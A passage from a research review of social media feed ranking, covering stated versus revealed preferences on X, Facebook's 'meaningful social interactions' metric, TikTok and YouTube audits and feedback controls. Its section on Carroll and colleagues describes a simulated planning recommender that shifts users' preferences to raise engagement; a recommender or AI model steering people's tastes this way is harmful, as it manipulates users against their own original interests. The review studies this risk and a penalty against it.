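Even so, the tweets in the new feed were happier than those in the engagement-ranked one, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

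In an invented example, a left-leaning reader's pool of tweets contains three that attack the right and three that attack the left, and the engagement-ranked feed shows two of each. When asked which they want to see, the reader says "yes" to the attacks on the right and "no" to the attacks on the left. A feed ranked by those answers might then show two attacks on the right and none on the left. This would halve the number of hostile tweets, from four to two, but the reader would see only attacks they agree with.

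Partisanship fell for a similar reason, because users turned down tweets from the other side. Readers' opinions of either side did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement-ranked one. Milli and colleagues contrast users' rejection of the other side's tweets with the findings of *Automating Automaticity* (2023), a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues that defined people's own group by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking increased exposure to the user's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Political loyalty may therefore be partly a preference that people endorse when they stop to think.

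Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, and Milli and colleagues tried breaking the ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. The results also depend on the small pool of tweets, about half of which engagement ranking had selected. Users might accept civil tweets from their opponents if the pool held more of them.

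*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant used 15 real Facebook posts to design a news feed for one of three invented people (an activist, a "free thinker" or a young conservative). The participants' feeds mixed left and right about as much as a feed ordered by the posts' total engagement, but put more trustworthy sources at the top. Their order resembled the engagement order less than random orderings did.

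Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted for themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked what somebody else's feed should contain, with an interviewer listening. People may well want more balance in other people's feeds than in their own. Kim and colleagues had also chosen the 15 posts to cover both sides, which made a mixed feed easy to build.

### Users' values, their likes and their replies

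Some researchers have compared feeds with users' general values instead of their wishes about single tweets. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated how much they cared about each of the 19 values on a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition and societal security. A language model trained on human labels then classified each post in their feeds by which of these values it expressed.

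The researchers compared X's engagement-ranked "For You" feed with its "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user follows. They estimated how much more or less likely a post was to reach "For You" if it expressed a given value. They included only posts from followed accounts, so posts by strangers cannot explain the result.

Values such as rule conformity, societal security and tradition made a post more likely to appear in "For You". Caring, dependability and concern for all people made it less likely. Epstein and colleagues then compared this order with each participant's own ranking of the values, using Spearman's rank correlation:

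ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. ρ is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. The feed favoured five of the values in the order societal security, tradition, preservation of nature, universal concern and caring. Suppose a user ranks them as caring, tradition, societal security, universal concern and preservation of nature. The positions differ by 2, 0, 2, 0 and 4, the squares add up to 24, and ρ is −0.2.

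Among the real participants, the feed had a mildly negative average correlation (−0.150) with what people said they valued. The posts available from accounts they followed correlated at 0.302 with their values, with no difference between the parties. People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but the ranking favoured the posts from those accounts that matched less well.

| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
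|---|---|---|
| Values that "For You" favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In both studies, the misalignment is clear for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans, whose estimate is positive in one study and negative in the other. Epstein and colleagues appear to have used a single set of estimates of what the feed favoured, fitted to all participants together. If so, the party difference shows that Republicans' values are closer to what X's feed favours overall, but not that X tailors each Democrat's feed against them.

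The rows on engagement suggest that replies are a cause of this gap. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they were less selective about what they replied to, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Stanford HAI's summary, that users engage more with content they disagree with, is therefore too broad. Because X's 2023 weights favoured replies so heavily, a few arguments could influence ranking more than many likes.

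The evidence for this explanation is thin. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8 per cent of those actions (about 65) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say their findings fit the explanation but that it still needs a causal test. X may also have changed the ranking since. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". He said that X had since raised the weight of predicted replies for friends' posts and that, by his own figure, this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The change came nearly two years after Epstein and colleagues collected their data.

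Kim and colleagues found that people's engagement with news also differed from what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy sites and hyper-partisan pages. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but while scrolling they had not engaged with high-quality sources any more than with low-quality ones.

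That result partly reflects how Kim and colleagues chose the 20 participants. They wanted to interview people about the gap, so they kept only those who had engaged with a type of low-quality post but given it at most one coin. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 qualified, but the criterion was easy to meet. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so giving a post one coin is hardly a rejection. The study is more useful for how people describe the experience. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting a flood of similar ones.

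### What the feed amplifies when no user is involved

Real users have years of history on a platform, which makes it hard to tell what the algorithm adds. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by opening 1,120 new accounts on X and letting the language model GPT-4o operate them. This was a sock-puppet audit, a test with accounts that the researchers control, but GPT-4o chose the actions rather than following a fixed script.

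Each account followed one of 14 written personas, with an age, a home town and a political outlook drawn from census and survey data. From 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November, each account ran up to eight ten-minute sessions a day, half on "For You" and half on "Following". The model read each post, then liked it, followed its author, read the replies or ignored it. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views.

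For each kind of content, Morosini and colleagues divided its share of the "For You" feed by its share of "Following" and subtracted 1. Asterisks mark changes that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Content | Share of "Following" | Change in "For You" | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
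| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

These are relative changes. Toxic posts rose from 3.9 per cent of the feed to about 5.4 per cent. Political posts rose from 38 per cent to about 43 per cent, which is a smaller relative increase but added more posts to the feed.

The audit measures amplification, not preference. It didn't ask users whether they wanted these posts, and GPT-4o's choices stand in for users' behaviour rather than their wishes. The percentages would be the same whether every X user loved toxic posts or hated them. They can support a claim about unwanted content only alongside a survey like that of Milli and colleagues, whose participants wanted fewer of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked.

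The audit bears on Epstein and colleagues' explanation because it shows that toxic posts can be amplified without a user's own angry replies. The accounts could read replies but never wrote any, and the left-leaning ones still got far more toxic posts in "For You" than in "Following". The ranker may have learned from other people's replies, or from the accounts opening replies.

Several features of the audit could have changed the size of the effects. All the accounts were new, the period was unusually political, and the prompt told the model to act on at least one post in every five. "For You" also includes posts from strangers, so the differences between the two feeds can't be attributed to ranking alone.

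### Whether survey answers are better evidence than behaviour

All the evidence about preferences in these studies comes from what people told researchers. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because what people say often fails to predict what they do, and because people may give the answers they think a researcher wants to hear. People may also answer surveys as the person they would like to be.

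Milli and colleagues mixed the tweets, which deals with part of this objection. Users had no obvious way to tell which feed a tweet came from, so a general dislike of algorithms could not easily have affected their answers. But embarrassment could have, because users who were ashamed to admit enjoying angry tweets would have marked down the engagement-ranked feed, which contained more of those tweets.

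The answers themselves make it less likely that users were just trying to look high-minded. People trying to do that would probably have rejected hostility in general, but these users rejected attacks on their own side and still accepted attacks on their opponents.

The other studies are more likely to have measured users' aspirations than what they want from a feed. Kim and colleagues asked about an "ideal" feed, and Epstein and colleagues measured values, which are aspirations almost by definition. A person who ranks caring as their highest value may still open X for the football scores, and would not call a feed full of them misaligned. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) shows that a feed can be ranked by such values, but a low correlation between a feed and a user's values is weaker evidence that the feed is unwanted than the user saying "no" to a particular tweet.

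Aspirations can still be good evidence of what serves people. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Behaviour does reflect real enjoyment, as its defenders say, but stated ideals predicted whether people wanted to come back, so the experiment gives no reason to dismiss them as idle talk.

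Platforms also seem to find survey answers informative. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using post-by-post surveys in ranking can improve user retention. This is the judgement of insiders rather than a published experiment, but companies would gain little from predicting answers unrelated to what users later did.

Even the best of these surveys have weaknesses. A user asked about "tweets like" a given tweet could be judging its author, topic or tone. Each survey took about half an hour, which is long enough for people to get tired and careless. Milli and colleagues inserted test tweets with an obvious political slant and dropped the 296 of 2,026 surveys in which respondents failed this check, but they could not rule out fatigue among the rest.

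### Time spent and political attitudes

The best evidence for engagement ranking is that people use ranked feeds more. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on them. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, engagement rose when researchers moved American X users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). If people disliked what the algorithm chose, they could have closed the app sooner.

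Neither of these findings contradicts the surveys. The algorithm increased use but barely improved users' ratings. This could be because some of the extra time went to posts people would rather not have seen, or because ranking made little difference to any single post but saved people the trouble of searching. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where users have an impulsive self and a reflective self, longer sessions can leave users better or worse off. Distinguishing these possibilities would require ratings of whole sessions, but Milli and colleagues collected ratings only of individual tweets.

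A different objection is that the gap may not matter much. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues studied the effects of switching off engagement ranking on Facebook and Instagram. Milli and colleagues summarise the experiment as finding no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side, measured between two weeks and three months later. In their own study, readers thought worse of the other side immediately after reading a tweet, but that reaction may fade.

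On X, however, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching to the algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. The experiments covered different companies' algorithms and different political outcomes, so neither result contradicts the other. Together they suggest that any effect on attitudes depends on the platform and its ranking.

Attitudes also differ from preferences. A feed can show people unwanted posts for months without changing their opinions. The null result on Facebook and Instagram is therefore good evidence against the claim that engagement ranking polarises users, but it doesn't weaken the −0.18 SD result for political tweets, which concerns preferences.

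Like every comparison against a chronological feed, the experiments on attitudes are limited because switching off one person's ranking does not change what everyone else posts. If people have learned to write for a ranked feed, their posts appear in the chronological feed too, and the measured difference between the two feeds understates the effect of ranking.

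## How creators, users and the ranking model adapt to the metric

Over months, people who depend on reach work out what the ranking score rewards and post more of it. The ranking model changes too, because it trains on behaviour that its earlier rankings helped to produce. The best-documented case of creators adapting to a metric followed Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

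Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. In January 2018 its head of News Feed announced that it would also favour posts likely to start conversations (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research finding that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

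*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, reports that the company had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff never fully worked out why, and feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible because, as one employee said in an internal training video, people would probably quit an app that was bad for them.

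Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a "significant" comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

Stated preferences helped set these numbers. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a report carried by KVIA. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. But the survey responses were about feedback, not posts in a feed, and someone who values a friend's comment may not want to see the posts that strangers comment on most.

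Facebook's emoji reactions had a similar problem. Starting in 2017, Facebook gave them five times the weight of a like, reasoning that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed a stronger emotional response, as Nieman Lab (2021) explains. The emojis included an angry face, and a staff member warned early on that the weighting could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

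The change partly worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that comments were falling more slowly and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

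### What publishers and political parties told the company

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisiveness. His example, a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If only a tenth of those comments counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 48,000 likes, before multipliers. Peretti said that junk science and gross images also did well, while self-care articles and animal content did poorly, and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

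Peretti had an interest in blaming the algorithm, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. But political parties told Facebook much the same thing, and some of their accounts reflected badly on themselves. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Parties in Spain said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but used what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

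These reports show that parties believed the metric rewarded attacks and that some changed their posts accordingly, but not how much of the rise in hostility the metric caused. For example, insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party groups in the United States, which found that engagement with Republican groups rose sharply after the change although Democratic groups posted more often. That result comes from outside the company, but it measures engagement, not what users wanted.

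### Which fixes Facebook adopted and which it refused

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, attributed much of the problem to reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts reshared to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

The team later concentrated on "downstream MSI", a part of the score that raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. The feed could therefore show a user a post because of how strangers might react if the user reshared it, whatever the user thought of it.

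Tests showed that weakening this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix. According to her memo, he was open to testing but didn't think the company could "go broad", and Facebook would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, the same metric the fix was meant to correct.

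Facebook did change other weights. By September 2020, a reaction earned between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The company eventually cut the angry reaction's value to zero, and engagement did not fall, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, an index of the leaked documents, also lists a plan to stop counting engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments towards MSI.

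In August 2021, well over a year after Stepanov's briefing, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects. He added that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook has an integrity team. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Facebook's own researchers had made a narrower argument in the documents, that the metric was making public content on the platform worse.

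### A recommender that learns from its own choices

Creators can change their posts deliberately, but a feedback loop can form even if nobody tries to exploit the score. If a model underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos, it shows very few of them, collects almost no data that would correct the estimate, and continues to show very few.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform that offers evidence of what happens when something interrupts this loop. The experiment was part of a campaign to reduce late-night use, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and removed the bonus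 once it had served the user one of the videos. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in the campaign week, and total use by 2.18 per cent. These averages include many people who never received a reminder. Reminders reached 18.5 per cent of users in the boosted group and 2.3 per cent in the other, so the boost reached only about 16 more users in every 100. If the boost affected nobody else, late-night use among those extra users rose by about 93 per cent.

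The increase outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed up by about 1 per cent for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week. Luo and colleagues attribute this to *forced exploration*, in which the boost showed users a kind of video that the model had been limiting, and their responses provided new data that changed its later recommendations.

The contents of the feeds support this. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9 per cent relative to the comparison group and anime by 2.5 per cent, while videos about books fell by 2.4 per cent. Categories tended to gain more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in users' feeds before the experiment. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed served them, which suggests that it got better at matching videos to users within categories.

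Luo and colleagues consider other explanations. The celebrities may simply have advertised the platform, and a lasting increase in users' attachment to it would also raise viewing in every category. Use of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change. This makes a general increase in attachment less likely, though they can't rule it out. They also expected the largest shift towards celebrity videos among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

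An effect this large from at most one boosted video per user needs replication. The experiment also doesn't establish whether users were worse off, because better recommendations could explain the extra viewing and nobody asked users about it. But it shows that a measure meant to protect users can become training data, and that a test of its immediate effect could miss weeks of extra late-night use afterward.

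### What TikTok does with an interest in a polarising topic

Feedback from a user's behaviour can also push a topic out of the feed. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested this with 68 sock-puppet accounts on US internet connections in September 2025 and January 2026. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to check whether a transcript and description of each video matched the account's assigned interests. The accounts watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

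One group of 32 accounts first searched for and watched 25 videos on one side of a polarising topic. Over the next 15 days, each spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's "For You" feed. The accounts also watched any cooking video that came up, so the researchers could compare a polarising interest with a neutral one.

The results depended on the topic. The eight accounts interested in climate change received six videos about it in total, and those interested in vaccines received 126. The accounts interested in flat-earth content received 735 videos about it, but cooking overtook the topic after five days. The accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 political videos, and politics remained ahead of cooking throughout.

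The same loop applies here, since an account could not show more interest in climate change when TikTok almost never offered it a climate video. But the loop alone doesn't explain why political videos stayed in the feed and vaccine videos did not. Pecher and colleagues found that leading hashtags on the two subjects were similarly popular, so they doubt that popularity is the whole explanation. TikTok may deliberately limit subjects that attract misinformation. An outside audit can't distinguish such a rule from a difference in what the model has learned.

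The researchers also checked whether feeds drifted towards one political side. Political accounts that began with one side's videos kept receiving mostly that side's videos, with no trend over time. Four other accounts watched both left- and right-leaning videos. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. If the scale is the difference between the two sides' shares, left-leaning videos rose from about 85 to 90 per cent of the political total. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that such a small drift, in only four accounts over nine days, could reflect events in the United States at the time. Earlier audits of TikTok had found a tilt to the right.

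On three of the four topics in the audit, the feed led accounts away from the subject altogether. Nothing in the audit supports the idea that the feed leads everyone towards more extreme material, but a user interested in climate science might also object to being led away from it.

### When changing the user pays

Real people's tastes can shift, unlike those of the accounts in the TikTok audit, which were fixed by a program. A recommender that plans ahead may gain by shifting users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) analyse this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

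Suppose a user's present tastes bring 0.6 units of engagement per step, and different tastes would bring 0.9 because they are easier to satisfy. Changing the user's tastes takes three steps, which bring only 0.2 each. A *myopic* recommender, which considers only the next step, compares 0.6 with 0.2 and keeps serving the present tastes. A recommender that plans over ten steps compares 6.0 with 6.9 (three steps at 0.2 and seven at 0.9) and changes the user's tastes. Its target counts only engagement, so it neither penalises nor rewards the change. Platforms including YouTube and Meta have worked on training recommenders by reinforcement learning, a method that can optimise rewards over many steps.

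In Carroll and colleagues' model, a user's preferences at step t are a vector uₜ, and an item is a vector xₜ. The item's engagement value is the dot product uₜ · xₜ, which is high when the two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. Users tend to choose items with higher values, with some randomness. Their preferences then move towards what they expect the recommender to offer, because it is more convenient to want what is available.

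The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random when their preferences are near 80 degrees and especially near 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving preferences there. The recommender that planned ahead concentrated users' preferences in one region far from where they began. The myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect.

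To penalise such shifts, the researchers score each chosen item three times: by the user's current preferences, by the user's initial preferences (u₀), and by the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random (uₜʳ). They call the last of these "natural" preferences. The penalised recommender maximises the sum

uₜ · xₜ + ν₁(u₀ · xₜ) + ν₂(uₜʳ · xₜ)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. An item gets a high total only if it would also have suited the user without the recommender's influence. With all three terms weighted equally, the results over ten steps were:

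| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, planning produced the most engagement, but the items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty reversed this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is 30 per cent relative to the planning recommender without the penalty and about 8 per cent relative to the ordinary myopic recommender.

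A platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. A penalised recommender trained on these estimates scored 15.52 in total, close to the 16.05 it reached with perfect information. The estimates were too favourable to the unpenalised recommenders but still ranked them below the penalised ones.

These results all come from a simulation that Carroll and colleagues designed to reward manipulation. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of this undesirable influence occurs in practice. The two 2026 studies don't measure it either. The Chinese users did watch more of what they were served, but this could have happened because the feed got better at matching their existing tastes, rather than because their tastes changed.

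The penalty also depends on which shifts count as safe. Scoring by initial preferences alone would penalize a recommender for introducing anyone to a new interest. Random recommendations are a crude approximation of how someone's preferences would develop without a feed. Carroll and colleagues offer both baselines only as starting points.

### Users who act strategically

People also adapt to the feed, sometimes without meaning to influence it. In an internal presentation from May 2018, which Cameron and colleagues published, a Facebook employee argued that ranking had left almost no downside to accepting a friend request, because the feed would hide a dull friend's posts. If so, adding a friend became weaker evidence of whom a user cared about. Some coworkers disagreed in the comments.

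Other users try to steer the feed. Someone who wants more of a niche subject may watch and like videos about it more often than they would for pleasure. This turns an implicit signal into an explicit one. A model that treats it as revealed preference overestimates how much the user enjoys each video, though the user may still be happy with the resulting feed.

Some users try to influence the algorithm on behalf of others. In a survey reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 of 100 people recruited online said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, readers have organised to boost marginalised authors' books, which they believed the algorithm suppressed. Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to work out when such a campaign can succeed.

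The recommender predicts one user's tastes from other users' behaviour. It can't learn every pattern of taste, so it drops the weak ones. For example, 100 users might each rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while four users do the reverse. The strength of each pattern, called its *singular value*, is in this case the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 10 for the majority and 2 for the minority. If the recommender drops every pattern with a strength of 2.5 or less, it recommends the popular book to everybody, including the four who don't want it.

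Suppose 40 members of the majority rate the niche book 0.5 to help the four. The second pattern's strength rises to about 3.1, so the recommender keeps it and the four get the niche book. The 40 still get the popular book because they rate it higher. But if all 100 join in, the second pattern's strength falls to about 1.8, because almost everyone who rates the niche book now also rates the popular one, and the recommender can hardly distinguish the two audiences. The four then get the popular book again.

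Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign gives some users a better recommendation and no user a worse one if the added ratings lift the minority's pattern above the cutoff and each participant still rates some other item higher. These conditions are stricter than this example needs. They also simulated campaigns with data from Goodreads, a book-review site. Recommendations for readers of the chosen niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. However, the simulation assumed that 80 per cent of mainstream readers took part, which would be hard to organise on a real platform.

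The platform also gains. In the example, four more people get a book they like, and the 40 volunteers add 20 units of engagement. A protest against the algorithm can therefore raise the engagement that the platform is maximising, which gives the platform little reason to fix the original problem. The volunteers spend effort on a book they don't want, but the model's measure of user welfare leaves that effort out because it counts only the value of the recommendations.

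## What happens after a user says "not interested"

People who are tired of a subject may press "not interested" and expect to see less of it. X's published code shows that pressing the button mostly gives the ranking model one more example to learn from. On platforms that publish less about their ranking, researchers have to press the button themselves, or recruit people to do it, and record what the feed shows next.

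### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested YouTube's controls in a study for the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The study ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains that the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. The button sent YouTube different feedback in each of the first four groups: a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the user's watch history. In the fifth group, the button sent nothing. The sixth group had no extra button, which let the researchers see how often people use YouTube's own controls.

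Unwanted recommendations can become rarer even if YouTube ignores every press of the button, because people lose interest in subjects and popular videos change. Volunteers with the dummy button went through the same changes, so a difference between them and a group whose button sent feedback to YouTube should come from that feedback.

Ricks and McCrosky paired each rejected video with every video YouTube recommended afterwards. Twenty-four research assistants judged about 44,000 of these pairs and marked a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla's summary of the study, *Does this button work?*, gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented, compared with the dummy button.

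| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages come from bad-recommendation rates of 39 per cent with the dummy button, 35 per cent after "dislike" or "not interested", and 28 per cent after removal from history. Tubefilter (2022) reported the rates as shares of participants, but they are shares of video pairs. These pairs were unusually likely to be bad recommendations, because the assistants mostly reviewed pairs that a model had picked to include many likely matches. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports a rate of only about 2.3 per cent across all pairs with the dummy button. If the same reductions apply across all pairs, about 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations would resemble a given rejected video when the user sends no signal,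 20 after "not interested" and 13 after "don't recommend channel".

Many volunteers felt that rejected material always came back eventually. One user removed a video about a grandmother who fell ill from eating cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of similar medical stories, including the removed video. But Ricks and McCrosky found no clear change in the controls' effectiveness over time. Bad recommendations became rarer in every group, including the one with the dummy button. The controls seem to have let most similar videos through from the start, rather than working at first and then wearing off.

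### YouTube's objection

YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers, according to The Independent's *YouTube's 'dislike' button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say*. Mezha.Media reports that company spokesperson Elena Hernandez also objected to Mozilla's test of similarity. She said the test judged the buttons on something they were never meant to do, since "not interested" removes one particular video and "don't recommend channel" removes one channel.

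That is a fair objection to the 11 per cent figure, because someone who rejects one clip from a news programme may be happy to see the next. Ricks and McCrosky themselves doubt that pressing the button once should suppress a subject for ever, and accept that later viewing could justify showing more of it. But by YouTube's account, users had no button for refusing a subject, and they could not tell that from the words "not interested".

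The objection does not explain the results for channels. YouTube said users could block a channel from future recommendations, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. With the dummy button, about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. With "don't recommend channel", about 0.1 per cent still did, even within the first week. Some volunteers may have found the channel again through search and watched it. Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case, but can't rule it out from its data.

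The study is four years old, and its volunteers chose to install a tool for scrutinising YouTube. Random assignment makes the comparison between buttons valid for these volunteers. But YouTube may have changed its controls since then, and other users may reject different kinds of videos.

### Copying an account to compare two choices

A user can press "not interested" on a video or scroll past it, but can't do both and compare the results. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) solved this problem on TikTok by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages TikTok's phone app sent to report what an account had watched, rewrote them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them to TikTok's servers. The new account then had the same viewing history without having played any videos.

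To check the method, the researchers made four copies of an account with an interest in cooking and fetched the next 200 videos for each copy without reporting any viewing. The copies' feeds had about as many cooking videos as the original's, and far more than the feeds of three accounts with no history.

The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo classified videos using their descriptions, hashtags and other text. It missed about a fifth of the cooking videos that human raters identified, so the cooking figures are probably somewhat low.

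In the first phase, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos on the "For You" feed. It watched those on the topic and skipped the rest within two seconds. The topic made up 44.5 per cent of the 200 videos when it was cooking or sports betting, and 38 per cent when it was fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5 per cent of the videos, and sports betting and fitness 1.5 per cent each.

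Kaplan and colleagues then ran an initial test with six clones of a cooking account, assigning two to each of three behaviors for the next 200 videos.

| Behaviour towards cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Continued watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 16% |
| Pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cooking videos cut them by roughly half. Pressing "not interested" cut them by 84 per cent, to a level statistically indistinguishable from accounts with no history. The two accounts that used the button received only 19 cooking videos between them, so about ten presses each were enough.

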